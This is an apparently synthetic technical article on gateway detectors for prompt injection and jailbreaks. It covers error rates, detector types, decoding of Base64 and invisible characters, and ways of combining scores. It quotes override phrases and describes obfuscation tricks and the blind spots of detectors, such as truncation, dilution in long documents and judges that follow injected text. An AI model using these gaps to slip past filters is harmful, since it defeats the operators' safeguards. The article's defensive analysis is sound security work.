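# Detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks at an API gateway: single-category classifiers and combined scoring

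## What a gateway detector sees and how its errors are counted

Users usually reach a large language model through an application programming interface (API), where a program sends text to a server and gets the model's text back. Many organisations send all requests to the model through a gateway, a server where the operator can check, log, change or block them. Gateways are older than language models, and web companies use them to verify callers, limit traffic and calculate bills. Operators of language models also use them to stop requests that try to make the model act against its developer or break its safety rules.

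An operator can run a separate detector for each category of attack, each with its own cut-off, or combine several pieces of evidence into one score with a single cut-off. A combined score may catch an attack that borrows a little from several categories but stays under every separate cut-off. However, ordinary requests also carry small amounts of suspicious evidence, which can add up to a false alarm. Comparing the two designs requires first agreeing on what a gateway can read, what counts as an attack and how to count mistakes.

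### From client to model and back

When a customer types a question into a shop's support chat, the shop's application, which is the gateway's client, builds a request. The request contains a system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the customer's question, usually the conversation so far, and often passages retrieved from the shop's manuals. The application attaches a key that identifies the caller. The gateway checks the key, runs its detectors on the text, and either refuses the request or forwards it to the model. The model's answer returns through the gateway, which can inspect it before the application shows it to the customer. If the model instead calls a tool, such as an order look-up, the application runs the tool and sends the result in a new request, so one question can lead to several passes through the gateway.

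Inspecting requests and inspecting answers are different tasks, and *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 systems that supervise language models, scores them separately. It tests input filters on harmful requests and output filters on harmful responses. An output filter provides a check when the model has failed to refuse, and it has the advantage of working on what the model actually wrote. But many applications show answers word by word as the model produces them, so the gateway must either hold the text back or check it after the customer has read part of it. Every check also takes time. In *BELLS-O*, almost every specialised detector returned a verdict within half a second, while all but one of the general-purpose language models doing the same job took longer.

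The gateway can read the whole body of an incoming request, including the prompt, system message, retrieved text and tool results. The API key also identifies the caller, but it often belongs to the application rather than the person typing, so a thousand customers may look like one caller unless the application passes on a user ID.

A gateway often lacks other information that would help it detect attacks. The model's internal state stays on the machines that run the model, so a gateway in front of a hosted model cannot check that state for signs that the model is about to comply. The gateway also has only the system message's description of the application's purpose, which matters because a request for a threatening letter may be legitimate in a tool for crime novelists but suspicious at a bank's help desk. The gateway sees earlier turns if the application resends the whole conversation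 each time. If the provider stores the conversation and the application sends only the newest message, a gateway that keeps no session checks each message in isolation and can miss an attack spread over several of them. Waibl and colleagues did not test attacks over several turns, so their error rates do not include this kind of miss.

### What counts as an attack

The vocabulary usually comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications to August 3, 2026. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools for AI agents, reports that under this edition a prompt-injection vulnerability exists when input changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend.

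An injection is direct when the user, or somebody with the user's access, supplies the input. In a harmless example from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a user tells a translation app to ignore its directions and translate the sentence as "Haha pwned!!". An injection is indirect when the model takes in content from an outside source that the user neither wrote nor saw. In an example from *LLM01*, an entry in an earlier edition of OWASP's list, a job applicant's résumé contains an instruction to describe the document as excellent. When a recruiter asks a model for a summary, the summary praises the applicant.

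The 2026 edition defines jailbreaking as direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. In a mild case, a chatbot declines to write a rude limerick, so the user asks it to play a character without rules and then asks the character for the limerick.

An obfuscated payload uses encoding, unusual characters or layout to conceal an instruction, so that its plain words do not appear in the request. For example, "Cyrnfr fnl uryyb" is "Please say hello" with every letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet, and a filter that searches for English words finds nothing in it. The characters can also be invisible. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a security-training firm's guide to the list, describes Unicode characters that hide instructions from a human reviewer. Obfuscation describes how an instruction is delivered, whatever its aim, so it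 can appear in attacks covered by the other terms. Waibl and colleagues class encodings, rarely used languages and pictures made of letters as jailbreak techniques, along with role-play and appeals to authority.

The definitions of injection and jailbreak have changed, and sources still disagree on them. In an earlier entry, OWASP treated "direct prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as the same thing. SC Media describes a definition that widened between 2023 and 2025, and by then OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classed jailbreaking as one form of injection. IBM calls them two different techniques. The most useful distinction is that an injection displaces the developer's or user's instructions, while a jailbreak defeats the model's safety rules. Even so, Waibl and colleagues had to inspect one public dataset by hand before assigning it to injection.

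OWASP defines prompt injection by what the model does with the input, but an input detector must classify that input before the model acts on it. OWASP's 2025 entry even says a direct injection can be unintentional, as when a user stumbles on a phrase with odd effects. The workable substitute is to look for an attempt, meaning text that tries to make the model follow an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's or the user's. Waibl and colleagues similarly argue that a supervision system should not distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones, and should block anything that could be dangerous.

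Determining who wrote each part of a request is harder. According to Respan, the 2026 edition notes that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, the database technique that sends commands and values separately so that a value can never run as a command. The system message, user's message, retrieved documents and tool results all reach the model as one stream of tokens (word fragments), with no enforced boundary between them. A gateway can separate these sources slightly better than the model can, because the request arrives in labelled fields. However, many applications paste retrieved text straight into the user's message, which removes the label and makes a stranger's sentence look just like the customer's.

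OWASP does not expect detection to eliminate the vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get through, and limiting what the model is then allowed to do.

### Scores, thresholds and rates

A detector turns a request into a score, a number that rises with the evidence of an attack. The operator picks a threshold, and the gateway flags every request whose score reaches it. Some detectors match patterns, some are small classifiers, some are general-purpose language models that answer a question about the request. The bookkeeping is the same for all of them. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP), a missed attack a false negative (FN), a flagged benign request a false positive (FP), and a benign request that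 passes is a true negative (TN). Three ratios follow:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign requests that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.

Lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate and the FPR but can never reduce either. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the FPR, since a detector that flags every request catches every attack. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it flags the same share of benign requests, typically 1%, and then compare their detection rates at 1% FPR.

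Some systems return a label instead of a number, so the rule for interpreting the label acts as the threshold. Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, can label a request "controversial". Waibl and colleagues ran it in a strict mode that counts this label as harmful; a lenient mode would flag fewer attacks and fewer benign requests. They also excluded replies that contained no verdict, and counted a prompt as judged "harmful" when the model's provider blocked it. Other sensible choices would have produced somewhat different rates for the same systems.

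An error rate per request also differs from a rate per user or per attacker. An agent, a program in which the model works through a task in many steps, may send twenty requests to finish one job. At an FPR of 1%, the gateway would interrupt about 18% of such jobs when they are harmless (1 − 0.99^20), if errors were independent. Under the same assumption, a detector that catches 95% of attack requests would let through at least one of twenty different attempts about 64% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because requests from one source resemble one another, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

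### Why most alarms can be wrong

If a gateway handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them are attacks, it receives 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign requests. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 950 attacks and 9,990 benign requests, so about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct.

The detector is not a bad one. Benign requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so a small share of them swamps a large share of the attacks. If π stands for the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), d for the detection rate and f for the FPR, then

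precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matters, again for a million requests:

| Base rate | Detection rate | FPR | Attacks flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
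| 0.01% | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision to nearly a half, while catching every attack barely improves it. An operator who blocks on every alarm, or who pays people to read them, will therefore care more about that reduction than about the last few points of detection. An operator who fears a single catastrophic attack may reasonably prioritize detection instead, since the first row also includes 50 missed attacks.

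Benchmarks do not show this effect because they contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. The jailbreak set that Waibl and colleagues built starts from 620 harmful and 100 benign base prompts, so roughly 86% of it is harmful. On that mix, the detector from the example would have a precision of about 99.8%. Detection rate and FPR are better figures to take from a benchmark because they don't depend on the mix, provided that the attacks and the benign requests stay similar in kind.

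An FPR measured on a small benign sample is imprecise. The benchmark's input moderation set has 300 benign prompts, and the top-ranked detector flagged none of them. A detector with a true FPR of 1% would also flag none of 300 independent prompts about one time in twenty. A measured 0.0% therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate just under 1%, which could mean nearly 10,000 false alarms a day at a gateway that receives a million requests a day. The 300 prompts were also easy because Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content. Real traffic contains hard negatives, which are benign requests worded like attacks, such as a student's question about what "ignore your previous instructions" does to a chatbot.

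Most discussions guess at the base rate, and public incident records can't supply it. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition of its top ten, and Respan reports that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten by raw counts, although practitioners voted it first. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would look the same if successful injections were rare for some other reason. Either way, incident records don't show how many attempts occur per million requests. An operator can estimate that only from the gateway's own traffic, by having people label a random sample that includes requests the detector passed.

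### Attack by form or attack by intent

All of these rates require someone to first label each request as an attack or benign, and there is no agreement on how to label a harmless question attached to a jailbreak template. For example, a user might copy a page of text from the internet that tells the model it has no restrictions, then add "What is the capital of France?" at the end. The request has the form of an attack, although its intent is only to ask a geography question.

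| Request | Judged by form | Judged by intent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question in a jailbreak template | Attack | Attack |
| Harmless question in a jailbreak template | Attack | Benign |
| Harmful question, asked plainly | Benign | Attack |
| Harmless question, asked plainly | Benign | Benign |

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 requests: 100 harmful questions in templates, 100 harmless questions in templates and 800 ordinary harmless ones. It flags all 200 templates and nothing else. The detector makes no errors if requests are labeled by whether they use a template. If they are labeled by whether they are harmful, it still catches every attack, but its FPR is 11% (100 of 900) and half its alarms are wrong.

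The effect on published figures is about this large or larger. Waibl and colleagues label by intent, so a benign request in a jailbreak wrapper counts as benign. Under that rule, every dedicated jailbreak detector they tested had a mean FPR above 25%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest jailbreak detection rate of all, 95.3%, but its FPR was 81.9%. They explain that specialised systems respond to adversarial form rather than harmful intent. Labelling by form would count many of those false alarms as correct detections. In the benchmark's own jailbreak set, harmless and harmful questions use the same jailbreak wrappers, so labelling by form would leave no benign requests from which to compute an FPR.

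The case for judging prompts by intent rests on the gateway's purpose, which is to prevent safety violations. A model that names the capital of France has broken no safety rule, whatever came before the question, and blocking the request denies the user a harmless answer. Unusual form can also be innocent, since novelists write role-play prompts and programmers routinely send encoded data. Judging by form also misses harmful questions asked in plain words. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), which introduced the benchmark that BELLS-O succeeds, reports that specialised systems sometimes had detection rates close to zero on harmful questions asked directly. A vendor could fairly reply that a plain question is not a jailbreak and that a jailbreak detector is the wrong tool for it, but this means the operator needs another tool as well.

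Those who judge by form can reply that the text does not show intent. Waibl and colleagues could label intent because they had each question before they wrapped it in a template, whereas a gateway gets only the wrapped version, often without knowing what the application is for. Someone might also send a harmless question in a jailbreak template to test whether the template works. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, argues that attackers increasingly map a system's guardrails before they use an exploit, which would make early detection of probing critical. Meiri writes for Akamai, which has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a firewall for AI applications, but the reasoning does not depend on the claim. If most people who send such templates are probing, the template is good evidence about the sender even when the question is innocent. Measuring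 how many are probing requires data on real traffic, which a benchmark built from synthetic wrappers cannot provide.

The argument for judging by form is even stronger for prompt injection. The "Haha pwned!!" sentence is harmless in content, but it is an injection because it displaces the developer's instructions. A detector that checks only for harmful requests will let it pass. Something like this happened in BELLS-O, where the general-purpose models were instructed to look for harm and not for injection. None of them detected more than 69.2% of the injection prompts, while two dedicated detectors exceeded 90%, though Waibl and colleagues concede that an injection-specific instruction might narrow the gap. Intent is therefore the more natural standard for a gateway that blocks jailbreaks, and form for one that looks for injections or logs probing for later review. A gateway that does all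 of these with one score needs separate test results for each row of the table, because a single FPR mixes harmless questions in templates with ordinary traffic in whatever proportion the benchmark's builders chose.

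## How detectors recognise injections, jailbreaks and encoded text

Operators use five main types of detector to judge a request's form or intent: hand-written rules, linear classifiers that assign weights to words, comparison with a library of known attacks, small neural networks trained on labelled prompts, and general-purpose language models that classify each request. The fastest take a fraction of a millisecond, while the slowest often take more than half a second. Different types tend to misclassify different requests.

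An ordinary question from a developer brings out the differences:

> Our nightly job logged msg=aWdub3JlIHByZXZpb3VzIGVycm9ycw== and then finished normally. What does that string mean?

The string is in Base64, a standard way to write any data with 64 printable characters, and decodes to "ignore previous errors". The request is harmless, but it contains encoded text, and the decoded text begins with the same two words as one of the best-known injections.

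### Pattern rules

Most rules are regular expressions, patterns that each describe a family of strings. One pattern might match "ignore", then up to three other words, then "instructions". The detector tries each pattern at every position in the request. It outputs a match or no match, usually with the name of the rule, so reviewers can see what triggered an alarm.

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes two scanners of this kind. One looks for operating-system commands, signs of data leaving the system, invisible or lookalike characters, and links to remote images. The other loads rules written in YARA, a pattern language popular with malware analysts. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark of injection detectors, uses a simpler rule set with four groups of patterns: override phrases,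 attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play triggers and markers of encoding. In all three, a single match is enough to block the request.

Rules are fast but miss most attacks. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, reports that 75 patterns ran in under a millisecond and caught 14.1% of attacks, with 99.2% of their alarms correct. The exact figures don't fit the 524-prompt test set that Corll gives for them. That set contains 248 attacks, so 14.1% is 35 attacks caught. With 35 correct alarms, a single wrong one would lower precision to 97.2%. Still, Shire and Kim found a similar result on their main test set, where rules caught only 3.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms.

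The same rules also flagged 22.9% of a separate set of benign prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. A rule list can therefore miss attacks that use other words and still flag harmless writing about attacks. Because the rules were not trained on data, Shire and Kim take this result as evidence that the subject's vocabulary causes some of the false alarms.

### Word weights and a linear classifier

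A classifier can learn from labelled examples which words matter. First it needs to turn a prompt into numbers, and the usual method is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). For a term t in a prompt d,

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t)),

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the prompt, N is the number of training prompts and df(t) is the number of those that contain the term. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 training prompts contain "the" and 100 contain "previous instructions". One occurrence of "the" then counts for 0.1, and one of "previous instructions" for 4.6. Software libraries usually smooth the logarithm and rescale each prompt's numbers, so that a long prompt doesn't get larger values merely for being long.

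A term is usually a single word or a pair of neighbouring words. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), for example, uses both and limits the vocabulary to 20,000 terms. Shire and Kim drop any term that occurs in only one training prompt or in more than 95% of them.

TF-IDF measures how distinctive a term is, so a rare botanical name gets as high a value as a rare attack phrase. A linear classifier supplies the direction. It computes

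s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is a TF-IDF value, each w is the weight of that term and b is a constant. Training gives positive weights to terms that are commoner in attacks and negative ones to terms that are commoner in benign prompts. Logistic regression converts s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, and compares s itself with a threshold.

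For example, suppose b is −2 and the weight of "previous instructions" is 0.6. One occurrence adds 0.6 × 4.6 to s, which brings s to 0.76 and the probability to 0.68. If the prompt also contains an equally rare term with a weight of −0.2, s falls to −0.16 and the probability to 0.46. Harmless words can therefore offset a suspicious phrase, and several mildly suspicious words can cause a harmless prompt to be flagged.

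Word order beyond neighbouring pairs has no effect on the score. A security manual that quotes an attack contains much the same words as a request that carries it out. Corll names this confusion of use and mention as the main unsolved problem for such detectors. Corll's linear SVM flagged 51.9% of a set of harmless security documents at its default threshold.

Corll's classifier uses runs of three to five characters instead of words. It keeps 15,000 of them, records only whether each is present, and takes a median of 0.13 milliseconds per prompt. Runs of characters survive some changes that break up words, such as unusual spacing, and they also capture traces of encoding, including the "==" at the end of a Base64 string. By contrast, Rao and colleagues' software lower-cases the text, strips the punctuation, discards every token that is not purely alphabetic, removes common English words and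 reduces the rest to their dictionary forms before computing TF-IDF. The Base64 string in the developer's question contains digits, so the software would discard it before classification.

The choice of training data matters as much as the choice of features. Corll found that classifiers trained on loosely organised data relied on fragments of "secret", "password" and "confidential", which indicate a text's subject but give little evidence of an attack. The remedy was to match attacks with benign examples in the same language and of similar topic, format and length, so that none of these could separate the two classes. After stricter matching, false alarms fell from 356 to 62 with the same type of model. The second test set was also cleaner and about a fifth smaller, so the classifier itself improved somewhat less than this drop implies.

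### Similarity to known attacks

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The operator computes vectors for a library of known attacks in advance. When a request arrives, the gateway computes its vector a and compares it with each stored vector b by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

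The cosine similarity between the request's vector and a stored attack's vector is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity to the closest stored attack exceeds a threshold, the gateway flags the request. Rao and colleagues' version blocks the request and can report which stored attack it matched, so a reviewer can examine that attack. Adding a newly discovered attack requires one more entry in the library and no retraining.

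Most of the computation is one pass through the embedding model, and searching an indexed library adds little, so the delay should be close to that of the small neural classifiers described below.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* that this method can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. However, it cannot recognise an attack that resembles nothing in the library. It also raises false alarms, because general-purpose embeddings largely reflect a text's topic, and a lecture on prompt injection has the same topic as a real injection. Lowering the threshold to catch looser paraphrases also flags more such lectures.

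Long requests are also difficult because one vector represents the whole text, so a single hostile sentence in a ten-page document may barely change it. Jaiswal and colleagues found that long, reasoning-heavy prompts consistently got past the lightweight defences they tested, one of which compared vectors. Dilution may partly explain this, and so may a lack of similar prompts in the library. Embedding a document in sections reduces dilution but requires more comparisons, each of which can raise a false alarm.

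### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a neural network that represents each token (word fragment) of a text using the tokens around it. Developers turn an encoder that has already learned general language patterns into a detector by training it further on labelled prompts. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the encoder's layers then combine information from different positions. The last layer outputs one number for "benign", z₀, and one for "malicious", z₁, and the probability of an attack is e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁)). Unlike a weighted list of words, an encoder can in principle treat "ignore this warning" differently from "ignore your instructions".

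Three widely used models all start from DeBERTa, a family of encoders from Microsoft, but they detect different things. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the official description of Prompt Guard 2, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* limits that model to injections in English. It does not cover jailbreaks, and Protect AI advises against running it on system prompts because it produces false positives there. A gateway that sends it the whole request body, including the system message, is likely to trigger them.

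The third model is PIGuard, originally called InjecGuard. Li and Liu introduced it in *InjecGuard* (2024), and Li, Liu and colleagues presented it under its current name in *PIGuard* (2025).

Meta reports that the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 model takes 92.4 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the 22-million-parameter model takes 19.3 milliseconds. In Corll's setup, the smaller model took a median of 49 milliseconds, and the slowest 5% of requests took at least 324 milliseconds, so an operator should time the model on the gateway's own hardware.

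Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at once, a few hundred words of English. Protect AI's sample code truncates input at that length, which leaves the rest of a long document unchecked. Meta recommends splitting long inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. Rao and colleagues overlap the segments, which helps when an instruction straddles a boundary, and block the whole prompt if any segment is flagged. But a 5,000-token document has at least ten segments, and each can cause a false alarm. At an FPR of 1% per segment, and if errors were independent, ten segments would produce a false alarm on about 9.6% of harmless documents.

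Encoders can also learn shortcuts. When Li and Liu gave Protect AI's model the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", it returned "injection". They trace the error to the word "ignore", where the model's attention weights were concentrated, but attention weights are an uncertain guide to why a network gives a particular answer. Li and Liu got more direct evidence of shortcuts by feeding their own trained model every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model labelled as one revealed a shortcut. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using these tokens and added them to the training data.

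Raising the threshold does little to reduce these errors, because encoders often make them with high confidence. In one training run, Shire and Kim's own DeBERTa detector scored 32.1% of the harmless security-related prompts at 0.9 or higher and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower. Only about 5% scored in between, so a small change in threshold would have corrected few errors.

Meta's developer documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes the models as returning only labels, but its example code prints scores of 0.001 and 1.000. The operator can therefore choose a threshold for the score, or combine it with other signals, without changing the model.

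### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the request inside a prompt that typically defines an attack and asks for a verdict. The judge generates its answer token by token, and the gateway extracts the verdict from it. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) prompts the judge for a score between 0 and 1 and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default. Rao and colleagues use ShieldGemma-2B, an open safety model that receives the request with written guidelines and outputs whether the request violates them.

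Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, separate input detectors that characterise the text from those that infer what the sender is trying to do. They put screening by a second language model, or judge, in the second group. A judge has an advantage because the operator can describe the application to it. If its prompt explains that the users are programmers who debug log files, the judge can treat an encoded string as ordinary. The other four families of detector would need new training data or new rules to account for this.

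Using a judge adds delay, as the BELLS-O timings showed. The judge also generates its score as text, so nothing guarantees that 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are attacks. The operator has to find a suitable threshold by testing the judge on labelled traffic. Sometimes a judge returns no verdict, and the gateway then has to treat the request as either safe or dangerous.

More seriously, the suspicious text becomes part of the judge's input, and a model that follows instructions may follow the ones it was supposed to assess. Corll therefore argues that every request should go through a detector whose behaviour a prompt cannot change, with language models used only for the few cases that remain doubtful. Encoders and linear classifiers can misclassify a prompt, but they have no instructions for it to replace.

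### Decoding and scanning again

A classifier that reads only the raw text may find little it can recognise in an encoded instruction. Base64 encodes every three bytes as four characters, so the same word can appear in up to three forms, depending on where it falls in the groups of three. At the start of a text, "ignore" becomes "aWdub3Jl". With one space in front, the result is "IGlnbm9yZQ==", which shares no two neighbouring characters with the first version. A YARA rule can search for all three forms of a phrase, whereas a classifier would need to learn them from examples, separately for each phrase that matters.

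A classifier can easily learn to recognise that a text looks encoded. About 9% of the injections in Shire and Kim's main corpus are encoded attacks, while most of the benign examples come from general collections of instructions, where encoded strings are presumably rare. A detector trained on such data could catch encoded attacks by treating all encoded text as suspicious, and only a test with harmless encoded strings would reveal this. Li and Liu generated 435 extra training attacks in 17 formats, including Base64 and log files, which is only about 26 per format. Unless the benign data contain the same formats, such examples may strengthen the detector's association of those formats with attacks.

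A gateway can avoid much of this by recovering the plain text first. Hong and colleagues divide obfuscation into altered characters, ciphers and encodings, translation into other languages, and rewriting as code or markup. Decoding helps with altered characters and standard encodings. Translated or rewritten requests contain nothing to decode, so they need a detector that can handle the language they are written in.

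Detection usually begins with Unicode normalisation. Unicode contains many variants of ordinary letters, such as the full-width forms used in Japanese typography and the bold letters used in mathematics. The standard NFKC procedure replaces them with their plain equivalents, so that "ｉｇｎｏｒｅ" becomes "ignore". It leaves lookalikes from other alphabets unchanged, because the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" are different letters. The gateway needs a separate table to match these lookalikes. NFKC also loses information, for example by turning x² into x2, so the gateway should normalise a copy for the detectors and forward the original text to the model.

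The next step handles invisible characters, which NFKC mostly leaves in place. A zero-width space inside a word can prevent a rule from matching, and removing it from the copy restores the word. But some other invisible characters correspond to letters and can spell out a message. If the gateway deletes these only from the copy, the model receives text that no detector has checked. The gateway must either convert them to visible letters for the scan or remove them from the forwarded request too.

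Then the gateway looks for encoded strings. A Base64 string uses a known set of characters, normally has a length divisible by four and often ends in one or two equals signs. Hexadecimal text uses only digits and the letters A to F. These tests can match ordinary words, such as "download", which has eight letters and is valid Base64. Stricter recognisers also require a minimum length, a mixture of capitals, lowercase letters and digits, or a decoded result that consists mostly of readable characters. Text encoded with a letter-shift cipher has no such features, so the gateway can only try the shift and check whether the result resembles a language.

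Decoding must come before any step that lowercases the text, because uppercase and lowercase letters have different values in Base64. A decoder placed after Rao and colleagues' text cleaning would have nothing left to decode.

The decoded text may contain another encoded string, so the gateway repeats the search on it, up to a fixed depth that limits the work. If the gateway had five decoders and could never rule one out, three rounds would produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 versions of a single string. Compressed data can grow enormously when unpacked, so the total size also needs a cap. If a string still looks encoded at the last permitted round, the operator has to choose between forwarding content that no detector has examined and blocking a request only because it has many layers.

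Finally, the detectors scan the decoded text as well as the raw request. They can check the decoded fragment alone or put it back in its original place and check the whole request again. Checking the fragment alone takes less compute and prevents the rest of a long request from obscuring it, but ignores the surrounding sentence, which may show that the fragment is harmless.

Ordinary traffic often triggers these checks. Applications often send images and other files as Base64. Login tokens in the common JWT format are also Base64 and nearly always begin with "eyJ", which Corll lists among the traces of encoding that a character-based classifier can detect. Checksums are long hexadecimal strings that decode to noise, and source code is full of escape sequences. Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside ordinary words, and many emoji consist of several symbols joined by another invisible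 character. If Rao and colleagues' pattern for invisible characters covers these two, their scanner will block a harmless message in Persian.

Format can raise false alarms even when nothing is encoded. Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in JSON, padded them with other text or added a prefix in the style of a system prompt. Their three trained detectors flagged 78% to 81% of the reformatted prompts. The prompts came from a difficult set, of which the same detectors flagged 38% to 47%, so the change of format roughly doubled the false alarm rate. An unfamiliar format can also hide attacks. One of the detectors, based on the small encoder DistilBERT, caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary, but at least 99% of those phrased for medicine, law or finance.

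Training can make up for some missing normalisation. The same three detectors caught 97% to 99% of attacks in which digits replaced letters, lookalike letters replaced ordinary ones, or invisible characters split words. However, their training data contained all three kinds of alteration, so the result doesn't show whether they would catch a new kind.

### The developer's question in all five detectors

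The question about the log line contains an encoded string but no attack. The likely results below are inferred from the detectors' designs and have not been measured.

| Detector | Raw request | Decoded fragment on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Blocked if the rules include encoding markers, otherwise passed | Blocked by a pattern for "ignore previous", passed by one that also requires "instructions" |
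| Word weights and linear classifier | Probably passed | Score rises sharply because of "ignore previous" |
| Similarity to known attacks | Probably passed, as it resembles other programming questions | May be close enough to a stored override phrase to be flagged |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Depends on how much harmless Base64 the training data contained | At risk from the "ignore" shortcut |
| LLM judge | Probably passed, since the user only asks for an explanation | Uncertain without the original question |

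On the raw request, the detectors differ mainly in how much weight they give the encoding itself. A rule for encoding markers cannot take the rest of the sentence into account. Rao and colleagues' linear classifier would discard the string and assess the remaining question about a nightly job. A character-based classifier would retain the "==" and might add a little to the score. The judge could decode the string, although language models make mistakes with longer ones.

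Decoding then makes the problem worse for several of the detectors, at least if they receive only the decoded fragment. Without the log line and the question, "Ignore previous errors" differs by one word from the start of a standard injection. Putting the decoded text back into the request gives the linear classifier some harmless words to offset the suspicious pair "ignore previous", and gives the encoder and the judge the sentence they need to interpret it. This doesn't help the rules, because a pattern that matches the fragment will also match it in context. A gateway that treats a rule match as one signal among several would help more, because a plain request for an explanation can then still count in the developer's favour.

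## Theory: what combining signals can and cannot gain

A gateway that combines a rule match with other signals gains most when the detectors make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, a second detector adds little, and the combined score can greatly overstate the evidence against a harmless request.

### Rules for combining signals

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the detectors' scores for one request. A detector that reports only a match or no match has a score of 1 for a match and 0 for no match. The symbols t, l and u are thresholds, b is a constant and each w is a weight.

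| Rule | The gateway flags a request when |
|---|---|
| Any detector may block | s₁ ≥ t₁ or s₂ ≥ t₂ or … |
| All must agree | s₁ ≥ t₁ and s₂ ≥ t₂ and … |
| Maximum | max(s₁, s₂, …) ≥ t |
| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ≥ t |
| Weighted sum with an interaction term | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₁₂s₁s₂ ≥ t |
| Logistic regression on the scores | 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …))) ≥ t |
| Cascade | s₁ ≥ u, or l ≤ s₁ < u and s₂ ≥ t₂ |

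Letting any detector block raises both the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f, while requiring agreement lowers both. If the detectors' results are independent among attacks, and also among benign requests, then

- any may block: d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)… and f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…
- all must agree: d = d₁d₂… and f = f₁f₂…

Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and their errors are independent. Blocking a request when either detector flags it would catch 96% of attacks at an FPR of 1.99%. Blocking only when both flag it would catch 64% at an FPR of 0.01%.

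Flagging a request when its maximum score crosses a threshold is the same as letting any detector block at that threshold, so the maximum does not accumulate evidence across detectors, but a weighted sum does. Suppose three single-category detectors each have a threshold of 0.8, and a composite adds their scores and flags at 1.5. A request that scores 0.6 on all three passes every separate detector, but its total of 1.8 triggers the composite. A request with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 triggers one detector but passes the composite, because its total is only 1.1. An operator can catch such requests by keeping a high threshold for each detector alongside the composite, though this adds some false alarms.

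An interaction term between two yes-or-no signals adds w₁₂ only when both occur, for example when a request contains both an encoded string and an override phrase. Logistic regression works as it does on words, but takes the detectors' scores as input instead of TF-IDF values. Its probability always rises with the sum, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the sum.

In a cascade, a lightweight detector passes requests that score below a threshold l, blocks those that score at or above a higher threshold u, and refers the rest to a detector that uses more compute. Suppose the first detector blocks nothing and refers 90% of attacks and 10% of benign requests to an LLM judge. If the judge flags 95% of the referred attacks and 5% of the referred benign requests, the cascade catches 85.5% of attacks at an FPR of 0.5%, and the judge runs on about a tenth of the traffic.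 Even a perfect judge could not raise detection above 90%. The judge's error rates also have to be measured on referred requests, which are probably harder to classify than average.

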